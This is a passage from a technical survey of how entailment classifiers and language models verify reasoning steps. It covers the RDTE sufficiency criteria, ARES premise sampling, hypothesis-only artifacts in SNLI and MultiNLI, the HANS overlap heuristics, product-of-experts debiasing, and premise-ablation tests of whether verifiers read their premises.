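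Some of the EntailmentBank steps that count as invalid are debatable. One chain concludes that light years measure the distance between stars. An irrelevant sentence about light has replaced one premise, and the other, that stars are light years apart, is intact. The step is invalid by the benchmark's rule, but many readers would draw the conclusion from the remaining premise. Cases like this inflate the derived rate. The FOLIO rates lie in the same range, and they don't have this problem because people judged those steps one by one.

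The steps that the models wrongly accepted on FOLIO suggest where joint inference goes wrong. DeBERTa accepted the argument that an animal is either a monkey or a bird, Rock is not an animal, and therefore Rock is neither a monkey nor a bird. The premises don't state that all monkeys and birds are animals. Llama 3 accepted the argument that employees have lunch either in the company or at home, James does not work remotely from home, and therefore James has lunch in the company. He could work in the office and go home to eat. Each conclusion would follow if one more premise were added, and the models behaved as if it had been.

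### Deciding when the premises are enough

How much a step may leave unstated is a matter of definition. Weir and colleagues tried to supply a definition in a 2024 study, in which they trained a small classifier to imitate GPT-4. They borrowed three criteria from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that assesses everyday arguments. Each premise must be relevant, meaning that its truth affects whether the conclusion is true, and acceptable, meaning that the people having the argument can take it as true. The premises together must be sufficient, meaning that they give enough grounds to believe the conclusion.

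Weir and colleagues added a criterion for redundancy, which can also be judged only by looking at the premises together. A premise is redundant if removing it makes no difference while the other premises remain, and irrelevant if it would make no difference even on its own. A search program wastes effort proving either kind.

The researchers applied the scheme to about 1,000 arguments that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had generated, each with two or three premises. Of these, 267 were for school science questions and 775 were for HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia. Four of the researchers scored each criterion from 1 to 5, following more than 30 written conditions. The resulting dataset is called Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment (RDTE).

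One argument concludes that the film *Remedy* featured Frank Vincent, known from *The Sopranos* and several mob movies by the director Ralph De Vito. The premises are that Vincent appeared in *Remedy*, that he appeared in *The Sopranos* and several mob movies, and that De Vito directed several mob movies. All three premises got full marks for relevance and redundancy, but the argument scored only 3 for sufficiency because no premise establishes that Vincent appeared in the mob movies De Vito directed. A verifier that checked the conclusion piece by piece could find a premise for nearly every piece and overlook this gap.

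Only 27 percent of the arguments scored 4 or 5 for sufficiency, the range that Weir and colleagues count as entailment. At least one premise was irrelevant in 49 percent of the arguments and redundant in 36 percent. Two annotators agreed on 79 percent of the verdicts before discussion (Krippendorff's alpha 0.53), compared with 70 percent (0.34) for the labels behind Entailer and 61 percent (0.31) for a larger collection of GPT-3's arguments. Alpha corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The detailed conditions improved consistency considerably, but the annotators still disagreed a good deal.

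Sufficiency in RDTE depends on more than validity, so the 27 percent is not the share of valid steps. An irrelevant premise can hold an argument to a score of 3, although an extra premise cannot make a deduction invalid. For the science questions, a false premise has the same effect, so the argument about the six-legged rabbit would fail even though its inference is valid. But an argument can score 4 despite a small omission that a ten-year-old would fill in. A prover trained against such labels would learn to avoid irrelevant and false premises as well as invalid inferences. That may be desirable, but a low score doesn't show which fault a step has.

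Weir and colleagues compared existing verifiers by the F0.5 score, which favours precision:

| Verifier | Science: precision | Science: recall | Science: F0.5 | HotpotQA: precision | HotpotQA: recall | HotpotQA: F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf entailment classifier | 42 | 68 | 45 | 39 | 85 | 44 |
| Entailer's 11-billion-parameter model | 45 | 68 | 48 | 33 | 90 | 38 |
| ChatGPT with the scoring rules and examples | 31 | 97 | 36 | 30 | 95 | 35 |
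| GPT-4 with the scoring rules and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 49 | 74 | 53 |
| GPT-4 with the scoring rules only | 59 | 57 | 58 | 47 | 60 | 49 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's labels | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 | 56 | 56 |

If 27 percent of the arguments in each group are sufficient, a verifier that accepted every argument would have an F0.5 score of about 32. ChatGPT's score is barely higher.

The last row shows the small classifier. Weir and colleagues had GPT-4 apply the scoring rules to about 24,000 arguments in each domain, then trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on GPT-4's verdicts, a method called distillation. The small model scored higher than the GPT-4 prompt that produced its labels. Assuming again that 27 percent of the HotpotQA arguments are sufficient, the off-the-shelf classifier accepts about half of the insufficient ones and the distilled model about a sixth.

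The gain does not carry over to BaRDa, an older collection whose annotators applied a looser standard. The distilled model scored 72 there, and the off-the-shelf classifier scored 79. The distilled model was again more precise, but it accepted only 47 percent of the arguments that the annotators accepted.

Weir and colleagues also put distilled models into a search program that builds proofs. Its accuracy rose from 72.8 to 79.2 percent on EntailmentBank questions, with a collection of science facts as the source, and from 46.1 to 51.3 percent on HotpotQA. Proof quality also improved by about four points out of 100, but GPT-4 judged it by the same scoring rules that had produced the training labels. Part of that improvement may be closer agreement with GPT-4, whose scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.61 on the science questions and 0.44 on HotpotQA).

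### Longer premises and missing knowledge

The ranking of models is not the same on every collection. In *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) took 100 items from each of ten datasets, most of them with premises of several sentences, and had models and people decide whether the premise supports the conclusion. A RoBERTa classifier trained on inference data had an average macro-F1 of 0.63, Entailer's model 0.67, GPT-4 0.75 and the human annotators 0.73. The RoBERTa classifier scored 0.92 on claims checked against evidence, which resemble its training data, but 0.41 on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions that Sanyal and colleagues turned into statements.

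On the reasoning steps from Entailer's dataset, though, the RoBERTa classifier scored 0.87 and GPT-4 only 0.80. On RDTE, GPT-4 did much better than the off-the-shelf classifier. Different labelling standards probably explain much of this reversal. Entailer's annotators judged in general terms whether the reasoning went wrong and passed most steps, and Weir and colleagues found many faulty arguments among those that passed. A classifier trained on loosely labelled pairs can agree well with loose labels and still judge proofs badly.

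Sanyal and colleagues also sorted 400 items by the reasoning they need. About a quarter require a single simple deduction, and human annotators did slightly better than GPT-4 on these. About a fifth require several steps or combining several facts, and GPT-4 was clearly better at those. The rest, more than half, leave out something the conclusion needs, either general knowledge that a reader can supply or a detail about the particular people or events that a reader can't know without being told. People and GPT-4 did about as well as each other on both kinds, but both did worse when the missing piece was a particular detail, because they tended to invent it. A step verifier that invents such a detail accepts an invalid step, as Llama 3 did with James's lunch.

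Training on longer premises closed most of the gap between Flan-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters, and GPT-4. Flan-T5 averaged 0.71 on the full datasets before this training, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4. When Sanyal and colleagues trained it to answer yes or no, its average rose to 0.77. When they instead trained it to score the better of two conclusions higher, its average rose to 0.78. The second method's advantage was clearest on questions about everyday situations, where a wrong answer is often just less plausible than the right one. On Entailer's steps, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.85 and 0.86.

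The ranking-trained model then served as a filter on a language model's explanations. For each question, the filter kept the five explanations that best supported their own answers, and the most common answer among those five became the final answer. Accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions rose by 6 percent on average, but by only about 1.7 percent when ChatGPT wrote the explanations. The filter treated a whole explanation as one joined premise and the answer as its conclusion, so an explanation with an invalid step in the middle can still pass if it includes the statements needed to support the answer.

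### Choosing which premises to join

If the joined premises include all the earlier conclusions in a chain, a wrong one can support the next step. ARES (You et al.) addresses this by including each earlier conclusion with a probability equal to its own entailment score. Suppose a conclusion scores 0.2, and the next claim scores 0.95 with that conclusion among its premises and 0.05 without it. Joining all the premises gives the claim a score of 0.95, while ARES gives it 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.23.

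A chain with many claims has too many possible combinations of premises to test them all, so ARES draws a random sample and averages the results. You et al. prove how many draws are enough. For ten derived claims and an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, their formula gives 300 draws, or up to 3,000 calls to the entailment model. The proof holds for any entailment model, however inaccurate, because it bounds only the sampling error in the average score, not how often the model accepts invalid steps.

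On PRMBench and DeltaBench, ARES and simple joining differed by little more than their margins of error, whichever model was used as the judge. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, ARES scored 0.71 on DeltaBench and simple joining scored 0.70. ARES had a large advantage on very long synthetic chains, where its F1 score was 90.3 percent, 27.6 points above the alternatives.

Leaving premises out causes a different problem. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) checked P-FOLIO, a version of FOLIO in which people wrote out each derivation and cited the premises or earlier steps used for each conclusion. A language model translated the conclusions into logical formulas, and a solver tested whether they followed from the cited premises. Of 386 derivations, only 202 passed at every step and reached the required result.

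The solver failed 230 steps. When Ansari and Liza gave it all the original premises, 191 of these conclusions followed, so most of the failures came from an incomplete or mistaken list of premises. They examined the remaining 39 by hand and attributed 21 to errors in the human reasoning, 11 to the translation and 7 to the dataset's annotations. In a separate check of 50 steps that had passed, 46 translations were faithful, so some of the passes are also doubtful.

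A verifier that checks a step against only the cited premises will therefore reject many conclusions that the full text supports. Checking against the full text avoids this, but then a step can pass for reasons that the prover never gave. In Llama 3's argument about Sam the tumpus, for example, the context also states that Sam is a shumpus and that every shumpus is a brimpus. The full text therefore entails that he is a wumpus, a brimpus or a gorpus, so this check would accept the step that reversed the rule.

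## Word overlap and clues in the conclusion alone

A verifier given exactly the right premises can still accept an invalid step because of its wording. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI used certain words, and certain ways of reusing the premise's words, more often for one label than for the others. A classifier lowers its training error by learning these patterns, even if they have nothing to do with whether the premises support the conclusion.

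### Shortcuts and legitimate cues

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make a step valid. The first half of this definition is statistical. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write it as a condition on a feature a and a label y,

P(y | a) ≠ P(y),

which means that the label is more common, or less common, among examples with the feature than among examples in general.

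An entailment label describes how a conclusion relates to its premise, so the conclusion alone should not reveal it. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates this with the conclusion "Two children are swimming in the pool". The premise that two boys are swimming in the pool entails it. If the premise is that two women are swimming there, the label is contradiction, and if two girls are playing basketball, it is neutral. The conclusion is the same each time, so its words alone cannot determine the label. A legitimate cue involves both texts, as when the premise mentions a dog and the conclusion an animal.

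It is less clear whether using knowledge of the world counts as a shortcut. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that a classifier without access to the premises could tell that "Experts were sentient" was probably labelled true and "The campaign was sentient" false. They accept that this may count as understanding language. For a step verifier it is a shortcut, because a conclusion can be true without following from the premises. Reliance on world knowledge is probably why Sadeddine and Suchanek's system accepted the argument about Djokovic.

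### Classifiers that get only the conclusion

In 2018, three groups measured how well conclusions alone predict the labels, each by training a classifier on a dataset with the premises removed. If the conclusions held no clues, such a classifier could do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right about a third of the time on SNLI and MultiNLI.

Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, which multiplies one probability per word and ignores word order. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak and colleagues used a neural network that processes the words in order. The table gives the percentage of labels each classifier predicted correctly.

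| Conclusion-only classifier | SNLI | MultiNLI, sources seen in training | MultiNLI, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Naive Bayes (Tsuchiya) | 63.3 | – | – |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

In Tsuchiya's breakdown by label, naive Bayes labelled 2,275 of the 3,368 entailed test conclusions as entailed, a recall of 68 percent. It also gave that label to 1,350 of the 6,456 others, a false acceptance rate of 21 percent. These figures would make the classifier look usable as a verifier, although its only input was the conclusion.

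The clues come largely from asking people to write a sentence for a given label. Poliak and colleagues tested the conclusion-only classifier on ten datasets, and it did far better than always guessing the most common label on the two written this way. It also beat that baseline on four of the other eight, though usually by less. It did no better than the baseline on Lai and colleagues' Multiple Premise Entailment, whose conclusions existed before anyone labelled them.

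The telltale words reflect how the workers did their task. To write a true description, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" point to entailment. For a description that might be true, they added a detail or a reason, so "tall", "first" and "because" point to neutral. "Nobody" and "no" point to contradiction, as does "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photograph. In Poliak and colleagues' sample, all 52 uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88 percent of the 108 uses of "sleeping". Neutral conclusions also tend to be longer than entailed ones. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral conclusion in SNLI had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60 percent of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

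Some of these words probably came from the example in SNLI's instructions, which mentions animals outdoors and pets on a couch. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that 81 percent of the 477 uses of "couch" in a large sample of SNLI were in contradictions.

A classifier trained on complete pairs could ignore these clues. To test whether it did, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an easy part, which their conclusion-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had mislabelled. The best of three strong models of the time scored 93.4 percent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the hard part. On MultiNLI it scored 87.6 and 64.1 percent. These models must have used the premises, since they did far better than chance on the hard part. But the hard part may also contain more ambiguous pairs, so the gap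 doesn't measure exactly how much the models relied on clues.

### How one word shifts a probability

Suppose a training set has 1,000 conclusions with each label. "Outdoors" appears in 28 of the entailed conclusions, 4 of the neutral ones and 3 of the contradictions. Of the 35 conclusions with the word, 28 are entailed, so

P(entailment | "outdoors") = 28 / 35 = 0.80,

although the word appears in fewer than 3 percent of entailed conclusions.

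Now suppose a verifier has to judge the step from "The hikers left the hut at dawn" to "The hikers spent the day outdoors". The premise leaves this open, since they may have walked to a museum. Judging by everything except the word "outdoors", the classifier gives 0.30 to entailment, 0.50 to neutral and 0.20 to contradiction. Naive Bayes takes the word into account by multiplying each probability by the word's frequency under that label and rescaling the results to sum to one:

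| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Frequency of "outdoors" | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Product | 0.0084 | 0.0020 | 0.0006 |
| After rescaling | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

One word changed the verdict from neutral to entailment. The step would have failed if the prover had written "in the open air" and that phrase were equally common under all three labels. A neural network does not follow this formula exactly, but training pushes it in the same direction. In the softmax formula, raising the entailment score by about 1.9 relative to the neutral score would produce the same shift, because exp(1.9) is roughly 7, the ratio of 0.028 to 0.004.

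The word "outdoors" in a conclusion raises the entailment score, so it causes a verifier to accept invalid steps. "Because" and "nobody" lower the score, so they mainly cause it to reject valid ones. These rejections are a nuisance in proofs, where conclusions often state reasons or rule something out.

### Three heuristics about reused words

Other shortcuts depend on how the conclusion reuses the premise's words. Gururangan and colleagues found that in SNLI, 8.8 percent of entailed conclusions consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the rest. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers had learned three heuristics from such patterns. A classifier using the lexical-overlap heuristic accepts any conclusion built from the premise's words, in whatever order. With the subsequence heuristic, it accepts any unbroken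 string of words from the premise, and with the constituent heuristic, it accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

These rules work well on the training data. In MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fit the lexical-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right in 89 percent of the cases where it applies. The other two rules are right in about 95 percent. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise that is missing from the conclusion, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the conclusion is "I care". A classifier can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

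To separate the heuristics from real inference, the three researchers built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, producing 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed. One template pairs "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the invalid conclusion "The actor ran". They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so that a classifier couldn't reject a conclusion for being implausible. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each grammatical pattern the test needs.

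The four models tested were trained on MultiNLI and included BERT, then among the strongest. All four labelled nearly every entailed pair correctly. On the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent, they mostly scored below 10 percent. Crowd workers scored 75 percent on entailed pairs and 77 percent on the others, so people found the sentences difficult but did not lean towards entailment. Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

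BERT did better on some templates than others. In 49 percent of cases, it recognised that "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not establish that the doctor resigned, but it never recognised that the sentence fails to establish that the lawyer danced. It also never rejected "The lawyer called the judge" as a conclusion from "The judge called the lawyer".

### The same heuristics in reasoning steps

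Each heuristic would let through a particular kind of invalid step. The table pairs an example from McCoy and colleagues with an invented step of the same form.

| Heuristic | Pair with a false conclusion | Premises of the step | Invalid conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | The virus was weakened by the antibody. The antibody came from a recovered patient. | The virus weakened the antibody. |
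| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | The pump behind the valve failed. Engineers replace any part that fails. | The valve failed. |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | If the sample was contaminated, the result is wrong. The laboratory tested the sample twice. | The sample was contaminated. |

The constituent heuristic is probably the most dangerous of the three in proofs, because proofs use many rules, and a rule contains its condition and its result as complete clauses. A classifier that treats "the lawyer danced" as established would let a prover apply a rule without showing that its condition holds. HANS also has an "or" template, in which "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" does not entail that the artist slept. The invalid step in the Zelda chain has nearly the same form.

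Overlap is also a much weaker clue to entailment in proofs than in photo captions. The conclusion "Harry is red" takes all its words from premises about Harry and about kind people being red, but so would many invalid conclusions. Joining several premises makes full overlap easier to reach because they supply more words. A prover can also raise the overlap by phrasing an unsupported conclusion in the premises' own terms. If it copies a premise outright, the step is valid but adds nothing. HANS has only one premise sentence per pair, so it doesn't show how often classifiers make these errors on steps with several premises.

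### Adding counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues first tried the most direct remedy, adding 30,000 HANS-style pairs to MultiNLI's training set (about 8 percent of its size) and retraining the four models. All but one, a model that ignores word order, then did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall (84.4 percent, against 84.1 before).

To test whether the models had memorised the templates, the researchers also left some templates out of the added data. BERT did well on some of the missing templates, but its accuracy was 0 percent on entailed passives, such as inferring "The actor advised the lawyer" from "The lawyer was advised by the actor". The added data still contained passives that did not entail their conclusions, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, rejecting all passives.

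Deleting the misleading examples has a similar problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed conclusions, where it would become a new clue. They suggest balancing such words across labels instead, because each example is correct and the clue comes only from their proportions.

### Discounting a biased model

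A different approach keeps the training data and changes how much the classifier can gain from a shortcut. In a method called product of experts, a small biased model first learns to predict labels from the shortcut alone, for example from the conclusion. The main model then trains in combination with it:

P(y) ∝ P_main(y) × P_biased(y).

The sign ∝ means the products are rescaled to sum to one. After training, the main model is used without the biased one.

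Suppose the conclusion "Nobody is sleeping" is labeled contradiction, and the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each. If the main model gives each label a third, the combined probability of contradiction is 0.90. The training loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone, so training does little to teach the main model that "nobody" signals contradiction. If the premise were "Everyone is awake" and the label entailment, the combined probability of the right answer would be 0.05 and the loss 3.0, so training would push the main model strongly to learn what the premise contributes.

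Example reweighting pursues the same aim by making some examples count more than others. One version gives extra weight to rare combinations, such as an entailed conclusion containing "never". Ravuru and Srivastava compared these methods on BERT and on RoBERTa, a model with the same design but better pretraining. Their biased model used features such as word overlap and negation, which their own program had found in MultiNLI. They trained each classifier on MultiNLI three times and averaged the results, given here in percent:

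| Training | BERT, HANS | BERT, SNLI | RoBERTa, HANS | RoBERTa, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4 | 80.1 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 80.2 | 78.0 | 84.7 |
| Product of experts with reweighting | 65.0 | 80.0 | 78.6 | 84.4 |

RoBERTa's pretraining helped more than any correction to BERT. Debiasing lowered BERT's accuracy by at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI and did not measurably lower it on SNLI. Other methods caused larger losses. Erasing the shortcut features from BERT's internal vectors lowered MultiNLI accuracy by about 15 points, and giving extra weight to the examples a first version of the model got wrong lowered SNLI accuracy from 80.1 to 75.4 percent.

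The remaining errors are serious for a verifier. Half of the pairs in HANS are entailed, so a classifier that accepts every entailed pair and scores 78.6 percent overall must accept 43 percent of the non-entailed ones. On the same assumption, the best version of BERT accepts 70 percent of them. If the classifiers miss some entailed pairs, the true rates are lower, but not by enough to make either a reliable filter for this kind of error. BERT's gain also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 4 points.

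Evidence for debiasing against conclusion-only clues is weaker. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trained a small model on SNLI and gave less weight to examples on which a conclusion-only model was confident. Accuracy fell only from 89.3 to 89.1 percent, while the share of predictions that matched the conclusion-only model's fell from 49.9 to 45.0 percent. The second drop is hard to interpret because even a perfect classifier would match the conclusion-only model whenever that model was right, and Mathew gives that model's accuracy as 57.7 percent in one place and 45.8 percent in another.

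Mathew's weights also depend on how confident the conclusion-only model is, whether or not it is correct. An example gets a weight of 1.17 if the model is 90 percent confident and 3.95 if it is 40 percent confident. "Nobody is sleeping" would therefore count for less even when the premise entails it, although those examples could teach the classifier to ignore the clue. Product of experts, in the form above, avoids this because its loss rises when the biased model is confidently wrong.

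### Which shortcuts persist

A correlation in the data does not prove that a given classifier relies on it, so Ravuru and Srivastava tested for reliance by editing examples. A language model proposed surface patterns in MultiNLI, and the researchers used statistical tests to select ten that predicted a label. Another language model then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the relation between premise and conclusion, and the researchers measured how much the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. People checked 100 of the edited examples and found that 94 still had the right label. A single edit often removed several patterns, so the measured effect of any one of them may be too large.

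Nine of the ten patterns affected BERT, and six affected RoBERTa. The four that did not affect RoBERTa all pointed to contradiction. One of them, with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the conclusion, was strongly associated with contradiction in the data but affected neither model. All three patterns based on shared words still raised RoBERTa's probability of entailment. Better pretraining thus weakened mainly the shortcuts that cause false rejections and left in place those that cause false acceptances.

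RoBERTa also still responds to clues in the conclusion alone. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) found that, given premises with no useful information, RoBERTa was 23.3 points more accurate on SNLI's easy conclusions than on its hard ones. It did worse than chance on the hard ones, so their wording was leading it to the wrong label. Dataset builders now routinely check for such clues. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), which introduces a dataset of implied meanings, reports that a conclusion-only classifier does about as well on it as on other benchmarks, though this is a modest standard given the results on SNLI.

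Data written by language models has the same problem. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received and had each write conclusions for a third of the training premises. The labels were mostly right, and the researchers agreed with 94 percent of a sample of GPT-4's. But a BERT model given only the conclusions reached 86 to 96 percent accuracy on the three machine-written sets, compared with 72 percent on a matching part of SNLI. GPT-4 also reused phrases, including "swimming in a pool", which it wrote more than 10,000 times. A Naive Bayes classifier with only ten words as features exceeded 60 percent on all three sets. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may write more varied sentences. Still, anyone who trains a verifier on invalid steps that a language model wrote to order should expect the steps to contain similar clues.

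Large language models can also pick up the overlap heuristics when they train on inference data. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned a LLaMA and a Qwen model on a small part of MultiNLI. On the non-entailed half of HANS, LLaMA scored 39.2 percent and Qwen 45.1 percent, both below chance. A training method that uses written guidance about the task raised the scores to 47.5 and 50.3 percent, so even the better model still accepted about half of the invalid pairs. The small training set may have lowered the scores. The experiment also does not show how a model would perform with instructions alone, which is how most language-model verifiers work.

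Instructions alone do not protect against every shortcut. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) compared how common the predicate (the main verb or relation) is in the premise and in the conclusion. In one dataset, the average predicate frequency in entailed pairs was 209 for the conclusion and 36 for the premise. In the other pairs, it was 33 for the conclusion and 109 for the premise. Language models tended to predict entailment when the conclusion had the more common predicate, even without training on inference data, and such training strengthened the tendency.

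Word frequency is partly a legitimate clue to entailment, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones and a specific statement often entails a general one. But a conclusion with more common words can still be invalid. "The auditors scrutinised the accounts" does not entail "The auditors changed the accounts", even though "changed" is the more common verb. The fine-tuned models did poorly on test pairs in which frequency pointed to the wrong answer, so a verifier trained specifically for entailment may be more easily misled by word frequency than the language model it started from.

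## Does the classifier read the premises?

A classifier trained on conclusions alone shows which clues a dataset contains, but not whether a particular verifier depends on them. To test the verifier directly, researchers use premise ablation: they score a complete step, delete or replace one of its premises, and score it again. A verifier that relies on the premises should accept the complete step and reject the altered one.

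### Deleting one premise at a time

Let A(P, c) be 1 if the verifier accepts conclusion c from the premises P, and 0 if it doesn't. Its sensitivity to a premise pⱼ is

sensitivity to pⱼ = A(P, c) − A(P without pⱼ, c).

The average over many steps is the acceptance rate with the premise minus the acceptance rate without it. If the conclusion needs the premise, the ideal value is 1. A value of 0 means the premise made no difference to the verdict.

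A ProofWriter puzzle in Sadeddine and Suchanek's benchmark has a step with two premises and the conclusion that the cat chases the tiger. The scores below are invented, and the acceptance threshold is 0.5.

| Version of the step | Premises | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | If something is blue then it chases the tiger. The cat is blue. | 0.96 | Accept |
| Rule deleted | The cat is blue. | 0.12 | Reject |
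| Fact deleted | If something is blue then it chases the tiger. | 0.71 | Accept |
| Fact replaced | If something is blue then it chases the tiger. The mouse likes the cat. | 0.64 | Accept |
| All premises removed | – | 0.08 | Reject |

The sensitivity to the rule is 1 and the sensitivity to the fact is 0, although without the fact nothing establishes that the cat is blue. The score falls by 0.84 without the rule and by 0.25 without the fact, so this verifier reacts to the missing fact, but too weakly to reject the step. The score is low without any premises, so the wording of the conclusion alone does not get the step through. The phrase "chases the tiger", which the rule and the conclusion share, is a more likely reason that the step passes without the fact.

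Two verifiers with the same average sensitivity can behave differently. One that accepts 90 percent of complete steps and 30 percent of damaged ones has an average sensitivity of 0.60, and so does one that accepts 60 percent of complete steps and no damaged ones. The second is a much safer filter, so evaluations should report both acceptance rates along with their difference.

### Controls for the test

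A verifier can be right to accept a step that has lost a premise, because the remaining premises may be enough, as in the steel paperclip example. The control is to relabel the shortened step. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) deletes parts of the evidence for a claim and has people judge whether the deleted part mattered. For steps that translate well into logic, a solver like the one Ansari and Liza used could check whether the conclusion still follows from the remaining premises.

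The deleted premise may also have played no part in the inference, since provers often cite more than they need. In the invented-creature puzzles of the 2025 benchmark, steps written by Mixtral have 3.75 premises on average, compared with 2.03 for Llama 3. Sadeddine and Suchanek suspect that Mixtral's steps often include useless premises. Deleting a useless premise should not change the verdict, so high sensitivity to the deletion is an error. The 2022 fact-checking study therefore counts it as a mistake both to keep the verdict after important evidence is removed and to report insufficient evidence after something unrelated is removed. If two premises supply the same needed fact, deleting only one changes nothing, so the test has to delete both.

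Finally, the shortened input may be unlike anything in the training data. SNLI and MultiNLI always supply a premise, so a classifier's score for an empty one means little. Replacing the premise with an irrelevant sentence of similar length keeps the input in its usual form. Verifiers trained on deliberately damaged steps need a different control. The training data for NLProofS's verifier included invalid steps generated automatically, some by removing premises, so the verifier may reject a step merely for being short. Testing it on valid steps with equally few premises would show whether it does.

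### Deleted premises in the 2025 benchmark

ProofWriter suits ablation because its facts are arbitrary, so no reader can know from general knowledge whether the cat is blue. The benchmark has three altered copies of the same 149 ProofWriter chains, with 754 steps in each copy. One copy has deleted premises, one has negated sentences and one has irrelevant replacements.

The prompted Llama 3 judge has a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.87 on the copy with deleted premises, where 49 percent of the steps are valid. Its false acceptance rate is therefore 0.87 × (0.22 / 0.78) × (49 / 51), or about 24 percent.

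On the copy with negations, precision is 0.95, recall is 0.88 and 53 percent of the steps are valid, which gives 0.88 × (0.05 / 0.95) × (53 / 47), or about 5 percent. The published margins on precision put the two rates at roughly 21 to 26 percent and 4 to 6 percent. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table:

| Verifier | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps accepted: premise deleted | Invalid steps accepted: sentence replaced | Invalid steps accepted: sentence negated |
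|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 87–88% | 24% | 27% | 5% |
| DeBERTa | 26–29% | 13% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49–50% | 3% | 8% | 16% |

Llama 3 is much worse at detecting deleted premises than negated ones. This makes sense, because a negation often leaves a visible conflict. For example, one altered step uses the premise that all cold, smart things are not kind to conclude that Charlie is kind. After a deletion, the remaining sentences all agree with the conclusion, so the verifier has to detect that something is absent. GPT-3.5 shows the opposite pattern. It accepts hardly any steps with a deleted premise and accepts steps with a negated premise more often, but it also rejects half of the valid steps.

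Subtracting the false acceptance rate from the recall gives a rough sensitivity of 0.63 for Llama 3, 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.13 for DeBERTa. These figures are rough because the benchmark compares altered steps with different, unaltered ones, whereas a proper ablation would score the same step before and after the alteration. DeBERTa's low false acceptance rate is not reassuring, because the model rejects nearly everything in ProofWriter. Llama 3 accepts about as many steps when a premise is replaced with an irrelevant one as when it is deleted, which suggests that the shorter input does not cause its errors.

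Other experiments find that small classifiers do use their premises. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) started from examples that a conclusion-only classifier gets right, and edited the premises so that the correct label changed. A RoBERTa classifier trained on complete examples followed the change, even though the conclusion still contained strong clues to the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and datasets and to language models with examples in their prompts. Its results were less favourable, with reliance on part of the input varying by task and dataset. Edits that change the label also give the classifier positive evidence for the new one. Deleting premises is a harder test, because the classifier should withdraw its verdict without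 such evidence.

### Conclusions that the model already believes

Testing on invented facts rules out one important cause of error. When a conclusion concerns the real world, a model can supply the missing premise from memory or skip the inference altogether. The system built by Sadeddine and Suchanek accepted in this way that Djokovic, being an athlete, is a professional tennis player. The rule in that argument is that tennis players are athletes, so the argument applies it backwards, but the system never needed the rule because its entailment model went straight from "athlete" to "tennis player". Removing the rule would expose the error, because the step would still pass. Replacing "Djokovic" with the name of an unknown person would also be a useful test, because the argument would keep its form and the model would have no memory to draw on.

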